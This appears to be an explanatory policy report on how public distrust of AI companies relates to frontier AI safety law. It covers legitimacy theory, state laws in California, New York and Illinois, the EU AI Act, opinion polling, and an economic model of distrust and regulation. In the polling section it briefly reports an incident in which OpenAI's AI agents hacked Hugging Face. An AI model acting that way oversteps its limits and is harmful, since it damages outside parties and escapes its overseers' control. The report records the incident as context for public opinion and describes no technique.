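# How public distrust of AI companies shapes the safety regulation they get

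## What a legitimacy deficit is, and what safety rules AI companies face

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A handful of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Large majorities in the United States and Britain distrust these companies. Safety governance consists of the laws, agencies, audits, liability rules and voluntary commitments meant to prevent serious harm from AI models. Most of it is new, and the first American state law on frontier AI safety took effect only in January 2026.

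Public distrust could lead to strict safety rules or prevent workable ones. Voters who do not believe a company's assurances want somebody else to check them, and a legislator loses little by regulating an industry that few people like. This gives legislators reason to pass strict rules. But for a rule to work, the public also has to accept something, such as a regulator's word that a model is safe enough, or a compromise between people who want AI slowed and people who want it stopped. A public that accepts none of this may end up with no workable rule. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) expects AI systems that work well but lack legitimacy to provoke "resistance, regulatory backlash, and governance paralysis".

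### Legitimacy, trust and use

An organisation has legitimacy when the people subject to its power believe that it holds and uses that power rightfully. Abiri, a legal scholar, takes this sense of the word from the political theorist David Beetham, whose 1991 account has three conditions: the power follows rules, people can justify it, and those under it consent. An AI company can meet one condition and fail the others. It may break no law because few laws apply to it. Its staff may find its reasons for building risky models convincing while the public does not. And hardly anyone outside the company had a say in what its models will refuse to do.

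*Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995), a review of research on organisations, describes three types of legitimacy. An organisation has pragmatic legitimacy when its audience supports it out of self-interest, moral legitimacy when people approve of what it is and does, and cognitive legitimacy when they understand it so well, or take it so much for granted, that they hardly question it.

Someone might use a chatbot every day for letters and contracts and still think its maker has no business deciding how much risk the public should bear from the next model. In Suchman's terms, the company has pragmatic legitimacy with this user but lacks moral legitimacy. The user's views are consistent, since one is about a product and the other is about a claim to authority. As Abiri puts it, usefulness does not amount to authorization. A company therefore cannot cite its user numbers as proof that the public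 accepts its power.

A legitimacy deficit is the gap between the power an organisation exercises and the power the public accepts it should have. The gap can widen because the organisation gains power or because public acceptance falls. A company's deficit can therefore grow as its models become more powerful, even if its behaviour doesn't change.

Trust differs from legitimacy. It is an expectation that someone will act honestly and competently. Patients trust surgeons without wanting them to write hospital law, and many people distrust their government without disputing its right to tax them. Popularity is even further from legitimacy, since it is only whether people like the company. Distrust is good evidence of a legitimacy deficit, but the two call for different remedies. A better safety record can win back trust, but it does not resolve a complaint about who gets to decide. This is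 why Abiri thinks even a perfectly benevolent AI could face a legitimacy crisis.

A legitimacy deficit also does not show that a company is dangerous. *Legitimacy in the Literature* (Stephens, 2025) distinguishes being seen to meet people's norms from actually meeting them. Legitimacy as defined here concerns only how people see the company, so it may not match how careful the company is.

Companies have tried to close the gap on their own. Abiri's main example is the Oversight Board at Meta, which owns Facebook. This court-like body reviews the company's decisions to remove posts and publishes its reasons. Abiri grants that such procedures make decisions less arbitrary, but he objects that they can justify how a company moderates speech without showing why it should hold that power. The same objection applies to the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves.

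### What people distrust

People who distrust the technology think powerful models are dangerous no matter who builds them, and tend to want development slowed or stopped. Those who distrust the companies may be content with the technology if someone else controls it or outsiders inspect it. A person may also distrust the government that would do the inspecting.

People can distrust AI models, the companies that build them, and the public agencies that regulate them. The combination a person distrusts matters more than the total amount of distrust. A voter who fears the models and the companies but trusts public agencies can support a strong regulator. If she also thinks the agencies are incompetent or corrupt, every available institution looks bad to her, and it becomes hard to say what rule would satisfy her.

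### The tools of safety governance

The table lists the main tools roughly from weakest to strongest, by how much decision-making power each takes away from the company. Liability is the hardest to rank because it applies only after harm, yet a large enough judgment can hurt a company more than any fine.

| Tool | What the company must do | What the state needs |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish its safety plans and test results | Power to punish missing or false documents |
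| Incident reporting | Notice failures and report them by a deadline | Staff who can read the reports and respond |
| Audit | Open its records, and perhaps its models, to an outsider | Standards for auditors, and a way to keep them independent |
| Liability | Pay for harm it causes | Courts that can trace harm to a model, and rules on fault |
| Licensing | Show that a model is safe enough before training or release | An expert agency that can refuse permission |
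| Moratorium | Stop training or releasing certain models | Means of finding secret training, abroad as well as at home |

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how a government could move from weaker tools to stronger ones. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, as builders of nuclear power plants do. Regulators might eventually approve runs in advance, much as they approve rocket launches. Models could face a similar check before release. If independent tests did not show that a model was safe enough, the regulator could require more tests, more safeguards or further training.

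Regulators can stop a training run only if they know about it, so Belfield proposes that large data centers report their usage and, later on, undergo inspections. In one scheme he discusses, an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor learns nothing about what it is computing. He thinks these measures are feasible partly because frontier training is so expensive that a regulator would need to watch only five to ten companies. Cheaper or more widely distributed training would weaken his case.

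Each tool further down the table requires less public trust in the company and, for the most part, more trust in the state. Under disclosure rules the company describes itself, whereas under licensing an official's judgment replaces the company's. People who distrust only companies therefore have reason to prefer the stronger tools, but those who also distrust government have less reason to.

### The rules in California, New York and Illinois

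Three American states have passed frontier safety laws with the same basic structure. The laws cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. They place heavier duties on "large frontier developers", defined as those whose gross revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The laws use computing power as a proxy for danger because, as Belfield explains, governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained or even released.

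The laws share a target, catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The laws don't cover most of the harms people meet in daily life, such as bad medical advice from a chatbot.

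| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
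| Filing required in order to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

California came first with SB 53, which the governor signed on September 29, 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts that he had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, review it every year and follow it. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must send the state's Office of Emergency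 Services a confidential summary of risks from models it uses internally. The law also protects employees in safety roles who report dangers.

The legislators wrote into SB 53 their finding that public trust in AI "would significantly benefit from access to information". They also found that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, and that reporting across the industry was uneven. The law thus makes an existing industry practice mandatory and lets each company set its own risk thresholds. The attorney general can seek a penalty from a company that breaks its own framework, which no one could do when the frameworks were voluntary.

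As the bill moved through the legislature, lawmakers cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, according to a California State Assembly analysis. As a result, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for any company large enough to owe it.

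New York scaled back its law in a similar way. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment cut the penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, and defined large developers by California's revenue test instead of by computing power. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

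In other respects New York went further than California. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, while California requires it to describe only how it "approaches" them. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write further rules, including extra reporting requirements, and the large developers pay its costs. These developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file, which covers ownership and contact details. The requirement resembles licensing, except that the office does not judge whether a model is safe. The penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day.

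New York is still setting up its oversight of AI companies. The state's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). Registration opened in November, and EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the attorney general set up an enforcement team the same month. Governor Hochul also launched a university center to test frontier models independently, saying the stakes were too high to "simply take AI companies at their word" (SUNY, *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute*, 2026).

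Illinois added an audit requirement with SB 315. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. One supporter, in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*, said the bill "replaces blind trust with verifiable disclosure". According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the developer must hire an auditor with proven competence in frontier safety. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks only whether the company has complied with the law's framework requirements, not whether its models are safe, and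 the company still chooses and pays the auditor.

None of the three laws lets a state agency block a model because it is too dangerous, or gives injured people a new right to sue over violations, though they can still sue under other law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) nevertheless calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers of frontier models operate in these states and nationwide. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it.

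Much of this fits what Abiri calls thin legality, the outward forms of law such as published rules, stable procedures and regular paperwork. He cites survey research in China in which legal form alone made people see government policies, even online censorship, as more legitimate, though signs of fair treatment had a larger effect. It is uncertain whether this applies to American voters and AI companies. Abiri expects legitimacy built on form to be fragile in democracies, and he warns of "legitimacy-washing", where companies publish documents that do not constrain what they do.

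### The European Union's AI Act

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU's AI Act with the California and New York laws because those parts also require developers to assess and disclose risks. The Act covers more models than the state laws and carries heavier sanctions. The version adopted in 2024 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the model's training data. If a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents.

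These duties began to apply on August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market got two more years to comply. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it, and fine a provider that doesn't comply. The American state laws contain no comparable powers.

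### Strict oversight, capture and stalemate

Strict oversight means that a public body has the power to inspect an industry and to block or correct what it does, and uses that power. An agency with sweeping authority that it never exercises does not qualify, so the text of a statute is not enough to show that oversight is strict.

Capture occurs when an industry repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A weak rule, or one that companies like, is not enough to show capture, because legislators may soften a bill for fear of driving investment away or because a governor threatens a veto. The reduced penalties in California and New York are consistent with capture, but they would count as evidence of it only if there were also proof that companies brought them about and a pattern beyond one bill.

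Stalemate means that strong public demand produces either no working rule or a law that doesn't settle the dispute, which then continues in courts, legislatures or the market.

A case is a stalemate if it has no working rule or if the rule has not settled the dispute. Otherwise, its classification depends first on what the regulator has done to companies that resisted it, and then on who pushed for changes in the rule over time. Some cases cannot be classified yet. A modest disclosure law that companies obey, with no record of serious enforcement and no proof that industry steered it, could still develop in any of the three directions, and the American state laws are at that stage now. A case can also change category, as when an agency that began strict loses its independence decades later or a single disaster ends a long stalemate.

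## What polls show about trust in AI companies

Most American adults distrust the companies that build AI, and even more doubt that the government can regulate it. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation, from February 17 to 23, 2026. Fifty-nine percent had little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly", and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively. The two shares add up to 126%, so between 26% and 59% of adults lack confidence in both, and they are the hardest group to satisfy with any rule.

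Distrust looks greater when pollsters ask about the people in charge. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how much 1,202 adults, interviewed between September 24 and 27, trusted the leaders of AI companies. Forty-five percent said none at all and 29% said not so much, while only 3% said a lot. The combined 74% is 15 points above the February figure, but the polls used different questions and answer scales, so the gap does not measure a rise in distrust. The September poll also followed months of alarming news. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) mentions a July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

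Many people distrust AI companies without having an opinion of their leaders. In a poll for the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, 44% had no opinion of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. People also do not rate all AI companies the same, and a company can apparently have a good reputation even though most people distrust the industry. Anthropic came 15th for reputation among the 100 most visible brands in a ranking Axios (2026) published in May.

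### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center has asked since 2021 whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives the latest results, from 3,488 adults surveyed between June 22 and 28, 2026. The share who were more concerned was 37% in November 2021, when the wording was slightly different, and 38% in December 2022. It rose to 52% by the summer of 2023, in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and was 52% again in June 2026. The share who were more excited fell from 18% to 9% over the whole period.

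General concern about AI has been flat for three years, despite much alarming news and a large increase in use, but some narrower worries have grown. Seventy-one percent of Pew's June respondents expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64% in 2024. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of adults in Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. By September the figure was 53%. Pew's measure of distrust in AI companies was 59% in both 2024 and 2026.

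### How the parties differ

The overall figure held steady at 59%, but the parties moved apart. The table shows the share of each party with little or no confidence, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026). Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
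|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Republicans were more sceptical of government regulation than Democrats in 2024, but this had reversed by 2026. The White House had changed hands in between, so many respondents were probably judging the administration in office rather than the ability of public agencies in general. If so, the pattern could reverse again under the next president. Views of the companies also became partisan. According to Axios, Republicans rated OpenAI's reputation 1 point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026.

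Democrats want the government to regulate AI more, even though they don't trust it to do so. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,320 adults conducted between June 16 and July 19, 2026, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Democrats' two views are compatible if they distrust the government partly because it has done so little.

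Two polls found that most Democrats and most Republicans think AI is moving too quickly, but they differ on the size of the gap between the parties. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago. Between September 24 and 28, 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. A YouGov (2026) poll for the Economist had found a much smaller gap around the end of May, when 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. Republicans may have changed their minds over the summer, or the two pollsters' methods may explain the difference.

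The parties also share some priorities. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

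### Britain and other countries

Britons are also wary of AI companies. YouGov's *How favourable or unfavourable do you feel about technology companies* (2025) asked 5,697 adults in January 2025 how they felt about "technology companies that create artificial intelligence (AI) models". Hale's October 2026 article on newer YouGov polls, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*, says that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants.

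Britons also distrust the technology itself. In a December 2025 YouGov survey, only 18% of British adults trusted AI systems to make decisions or take actions, and 72% would not trust AI to act on their behalf without approval. No business sector had more people trusting its use of AI than distrusting it. Yet YouGov also finds that Britons who know of ChatGPT rate it better than the average AI brand in almost every respect.

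The public opinion chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly review by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI), has the broadest collection of comparisons between countries. It includes a survey from March and April 2025 in which the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. Americans trusted theirs least, at 31%, compared with 39% in Britain, 54% across all the countries and 81% in Singapore.

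The share of Americans who trust their government to regulate AI depends heavily on the question. In a Pew survey in spring 2025, 44% trusted it to do so effectively and 47% did not. That 44% is 13 points higher than the share Ipsos found at about the same time. Nearly as many of Pew's American respondents, 43%, trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively. Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the EU, 37% the United States and 27% China.

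Countries where people have high trust in government tend to be more enthusiastic about AI. Southeast Asian countries rank near the top on both, while North America and most of Europe are less excited and more nervous. These comparisons show that distrust of AI is not universal, but not whether one attitude produces the other or both come from something else, such as recent economic growth. American legislators who want to create a regulator start with less public trust than legislators almost anywhere else.

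### Why use has grown without winning trust

Americans took up AI quickly while their distrust persisted. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49% used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% in 2024, although Pew changed the question between the two surveys. In NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026), the share who never used AI for personal activities fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% in November. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), which draws on consumer surveys by the polling company Morning Consult, shows that trust in the AI industry peaked in October 2025 and then declined as use kept rising. AI was the tenth most distrusted of the 198 business categories Morning Consult tracks, after adjusting for how well people know each one.

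One reason is that people judge the product separately from its maker's aims. CBS News (2026) and YouGov interviewed 2,064 adults between May 13 and 15. In their poll, 68% said AI companies were trying to make tasks easier for people, and 78% said they were trying to give themselves more power. Many respondents must have said both, which fits Suchman's distinction between pragmatic and moral legitimacy.

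Heavy users of AI seem to view it less negatively than non-users. In the Annenberg survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next ten years, compared with 54% of people who had not used it in the past month. But 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of non-users, and about the same share of heavy users (69%) and non-users (68%) expected AI to harm privacy. If these patterns hold, signing up more customers will not eliminate the demand for regulation.

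It is harder to tell whether using AI changes people's views of it. People who already like AI probably use it more, which would make heavy users seem more favorable toward it even if using it had no effect. Some newer users may be reluctant, such as employees whose managers expect them to use it. People under 50 are about twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT, yet Gottfried and colleagues found that 48% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37% of those aged 50 and over.

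Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), based on an online survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, concludes that using AI appears to raise people's confidence considerably faster than their knowledge.

The growth in AI use may not be steady. Annenberg interviewed most of its respondents twice, and the share using AI almost every day fell from 22% in February and March to 16% in June and July.

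### How wording changes the answers

Support for regulation ranges from about 40% to 90%, depending on the choices the question offers. The highest figures come from proposals that mention safety and no drawback, as in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults. By contrast, a December 2025 Fox News poll of voters named a competing goal, and two surveys in Stanford's index made it easier to hesitate or disagree.

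| Survey | Choice put to respondents | Share on the side of regulation or caution |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, July 2026 | Support or oppose independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment | 89% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Support or oppose independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development" | 86% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | A careful approach, or rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% |
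| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July 2026 | The government has done too little, too much or about the right amount | 68% |
| 50-state survey in Stanford HAI, 2025 | Federal regulation will not go far enough, will go too far, or not sure | 41%, with 27% saying too far |
| Ipsos and Google survey in Stanford HAI, many countries | Protecting industries through regulation, or advancing science and medicine | 41% |

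The rows measure different things, so the table doesn't show a single opinion weakening. It shows how much a campaigner can gain by choosing which question to ask. About a third of people in the 50-state survey said they were not sure. Polls that offer only support or opposition as answers don't record this group.

Respondents also support strong rules almost as much as weak ones. In Verasight's survey, 89% wanted companies to disclose safety test results, 89% wanted independent review before deployment, and 80% wanted the federal government to have authority to block a risky system. A legislator could cite the 89% whether they passed only the disclosure rule or went much further.

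The phrase about slowing AI down in Quinnipiac's question probably doesn't describe a drawback for most people. Nearly two-thirds of adults already think AI is moving too fast, and to them a delay is a benefit. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and another 47% wanted them to slow down. Drawbacks that might matter to these respondents include a higher bill, a lost job or a later cure for a disease. The Ipsos and Google question comes closest to testing this because it mentions science and medicine, and there 41% chose regulation and 58% chose the alternative. But that regulation was meant to protect industries, so the result is weak evidence about support for rules against catastrophic accidents.

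Regulation could also set the United States back in its competition with China, and poll answers on this vary too. Pew Research Center (2026) found in June that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, so an advocate could cite either 43% or 77%. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 69% agreed that it was important to stay ahead of China, while 81% put safety before innovation. Claims Journal notes that it is unclear how people would rank safety against the race with China. The Fox News question did make people choose, and far more chose caution, but it asked about a "careful approach" rather than any particular law.

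The answers to the questions in the table show that most people like the idea of safety rules. They don't show how many would accept a real sacrifice to have them, because each question describes a single choice and none varies the cost. A survey experiment could measure this by randomly assigning respondents to versions of one proposal with different costs, such as $5 or $50 a month on household bills, and seeing how quickly support fell as the cost rose.

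Organisations that want regulation pay for many of the polls on it. In a poll for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, nearly three-quarters of adults supported slow and heavily regulated development. The AI Policy Institute, which also favours regulation, surveyed 3,969 likely voters in eight states for *New Polling* (2026). Sponsorship is a reason for care, but Quinnipiac, which is independent, found about as much support for slowing or stopping development as the Future of Life Institute did. Sponsors may influence polls mainly through the questions they ask and the answers they allow.

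Support for the industry overseeing AI depends partly on which alternatives a poll offers. The Future of Life Institute's respondents placed AI companies fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, the technology industry came first with 28%, but the main alternatives were politicians. State governments received 26%, Congress 24% and the president 11%, so about six in ten voters wanted some part of government in charge but disagreed on which. Verasight's survey also found distrust of rules written by the industry, with 43% saying they would mainly benefit the companies and 9% saying they would mainly protect the public.

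### Opinion and salience

Salience is how much voters notice an issue and let it affect their vote, whatever their opinion on it. AI ranks lower in salience than the size of the majorities would suggest. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, found that about four in ten voters in the November 2026 midterms named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left at most about three in ten for all other issues combined, including AI. The pattern is similar in Britain, where 88% of adults considered the cost of living an important issue, 78% the National Health Service and 70% the economy, according to June 2026 results from the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026).

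Questions that mention AI first give a very different impression. Harbath reports in *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* that 81% of voters called it essential or important for presidential candidates in 2028 to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Few people would tell an interviewer that such a plan is unimportant, and agreeing is easy because they don't have to weigh AI against other issues, as they must when they choose between candidates.

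A ranking of issues may still understate AI's influence. A truck driver who fears that AI will take his job might name the economy as his top issue, and so might a homeowner who blames a data center for her electricity bill. Opinion has moved fastest on data centers. In Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to building new ones nearby rose from 49% to 61% in about four months, while the share who wanted more regulation of AI rose only from 65% to 68%, a change within the margin of error. Quinnipiac found a similar rise, from 65% in March to 72% in September.

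Some pollsters have asked about votes directly. Demand Progress (2025), which opposes federal limits on state AI laws, asked voters whether they would be more or less likely to support a member of Congress who backed a bill blocking those laws. But a Democrat who says she would be less likely to vote for a Republican may never have considered voting for one, and the question leaves out everything else that separates two candidates. Even voters who care strongly about AI may not know which party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% said neither party could do a good job.

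The polls show that majorities in both parties think AI is moving too fast and want the government to do more about it. But they don't measure how many people would vote against their party, or give up something else they want from a candidate, to get stricter rules. To find out, researchers would need to randomly vary a candidate's position on AI while holding party and economic policy fixed, or compare votes in real elections where the candidates clearly disagreed about AI.

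## How distrust creates demand for regulation

Most Americans want more AI regulation from a government they don't trust to regulate AI well. Similarly, people in countries with corrupt governments often want more government control of business. The standard explanation comes from *Regulation and Distrust* (2010), by Aghion, Algan and colleagues. In its mathematical model, people who expect businesses to harm them vote for regulation even though they know officials take bribes. Regulation then gives people a reason to become dishonest, which keeps distrust high.

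### The model

Each person in the model is either civic or uncivic. Civic people run honest businesses and neither pay nor take bribes. Uncivic people do both, and their businesses harm others, for example through pollution or dangerous products. The letter α stands for the civic share of the population. Events happen in three steps:

1. Families raise each person to be civic or uncivic, depending on which they expect to pay better. Each person then learns how much he or she could produce as an entrepreneur. This output, y, is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. Anyone who doesn't start a business does routine work, which produces 0.
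2. People vote either to let everyone start a business or to require an official's permission. The vote always produces the policy with the higher average payoff, so the model leaves out lobbying and the other reasons why public demand may not become law.
3. Entrepreneurs who are free to open a business, or who get permission, do so. Everyone also takes a turn as an official. Officials can't tell civic applicants from uncivic ones, so a civic official refuses everybody, while an uncivic official admits anyone who pays a bribe.

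In Aghion and colleagues' model, each uncivic entrepreneur does harm e to society. They assume e is greater than 1, so the harm exceeds the maximum output of any business.

Under free entry everyone starts a business, and average output is ½. A share 1 − α of the businesses do harm e, so the average payoff is:

½ − (1 − α)e

Suppose e = 2. If 90% of people are civic, the average payoff is 0.5 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.3. If only 60% are civic, it is 0.5 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.3, and people would be better off with no businesses. These sums leave out the tiny extra amount that civic entrepreneurs produce.

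Under regulation, an uncivic official has to decide how large a bribe to demand. If he asks for b, only uncivic applicants whose output is above b will pay, and they are a share 1 − b of the total. His expected income is proportional to b(1 − b), which is highest at b = ½. A business therefore opens only if an uncivic entrepreneur meets an uncivic official, which has probability (1 − α)², and if her output is above ½, which is true half the time. The businesses that open produce ¾ on average and do harm e. The average payoff under regulation is:

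½(1 − α)²(¾ − e)

Bribes don't appear in this formula because they only move money from one person to another. The table gives both payoffs for e = 2.

| Civic share α | Payoff with free entry | Payoff with regulation | Voters choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | Free entry |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | −0.006 | Free entry |
| 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 | Regulation |
| 0 | −1.5 | −0.625 | Regulation |

The switch comes when about 73% of people are civic.

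### Why there are two stable outcomes

The policy voters choose affects whether being civic is an advantage. Under free entry, civic and uncivic people suffer the same harm and earn the same income, except that civic entrepreneurs produce very slightly more. That small difference is enough for families to raise civic children, and eventually everyone is civic and nobody wants regulation.

Regulation reverses the incentive. Civic entrepreneurs can't open businesses because they won't pay bribes, and civic officials earn nothing from their position. When the civic share of the population, α, is 0.6, an uncivic person can expect 0.05 from running a business and 0.10 from taking bribes as an official. Families therefore raise uncivic children, α falls to 0, and the regulation stays.

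Both outcomes are stable because a few more or fewer honest people don't change the vote. To escape the bad outcome in the example, a country would have to raise its share of civic people from zero to 73%. The good outcome depends on the assumption that honest people do slightly better when entry is free. Otherwise, families would have no reason to prefer civic children. Aghion and colleagues also built a version in which the advantage comes from honest people working together, and it has the same two outcomes.

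### Evidence across countries

Aghion and colleagues tested the model on up to 57 countries. They measured distrust using the World Values Survey question on whether most people can be trusted, and regulation by the number of steps needed to open a business legally in 1999. Distrust explained about a third of the variation in the number of steps, and 11% of the variation in how rigid employment rules were.

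Distrust of companies gave a similar result. Its coefficient was 1.524 with controls for income, education and population. Because entry steps were measured in logarithms, a country where 10 percentage points more people have no confidence at all in major companies has about 16% more steps. The coefficient on distrust of civil servants was 1.746, so countries where more people distrust officials also tend to have more of the rules that officials administer.

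The correlation between distrust and regulation disappears among poor countries. Aghion and colleagues point to former communist countries, which had high distrust but little regulation, and suggest that these had not yet settled into either high trust with little regulation or low trust with heavy regulation. They may be right, but the theory is harder to refute if countries that don't fit it count as still in transition.

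The researchers also compared individuals within the same country. People with no confidence in companies put themselves 0.2 points higher on a ten-point scale of support for government responsibility, and 0.39 points higher on a scale of how harmful they thought competition was. These differences are small, though they come from more than 60,000 people.

Aghion and colleagues call their evidence "consistent with, if not proving" the claim that distrust causes regulation, and they note that a country's legal tradition might have shaped both. They also measure a kind of regulation very different from AI safety rules. A country can make it easy to register a company and still inspect its nuclear plants strictly.

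### Wanting more of a government one distrusts

In Aghion and colleagues' model, when everyone is uncivic, corrupt regulation still has a better payoff than free entry (−0.625 versus −1.5). Banning all private business would be better still, with a payoff of 0. Although every official is corrupt, business does more harm, so voters want more government control than they have.

Pew's survey found that more American adults doubted that government regulation of AI would be effective than doubted that companies would be responsible. This seems to suggest that the public doesn't think business is worse than government, but the two questions may not be comparable. A person can think an agency is slow and ignorant without thinking it is as dangerous as the companies it regulates.

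The model's case for a corrupt regulator over none also fits AI poorly. Corrupt officials do some good in the model because half of the harmful businesses can't afford the bribe. Frontier AI companies are among the richest in the world, so a corrupt regulator would keep out few of them. Voters may want the regulator anyway, but the model doesn't show that they would be better off with it.

### Distrust of companies, distrust of government and fear of AI

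Later researchers separated distrust of companies from distrust of the state. *Does social distrust always lead to a stronger support for government intervention?* (Pitlik and Kouba, 2014) used answers from about 100,000 people in 37 developed countries. *Why does the confidence in companies* (Czeglédi, 2022) analysed 289 national surveys from 113 countries separately, then compared the results.

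Two other studies were about AI itself. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) examined a 2023 survey of Americans that covered measures from slowing AI development to banning some systems. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including the United States and Britain, in December 2025.

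| Study | Subject | People who distrust companies want | People who distrust government want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aghion and colleagues | Role of government in the economy | More intervention | More on some measures, no clear difference on others |
| Pitlik and Kouba | Role of government in the economy | More intervention | Slightly less, but the result is uncertain |
| Czeglédi | Role of government in the economy | More intervention in most countries with a clear result | No consistent difference |
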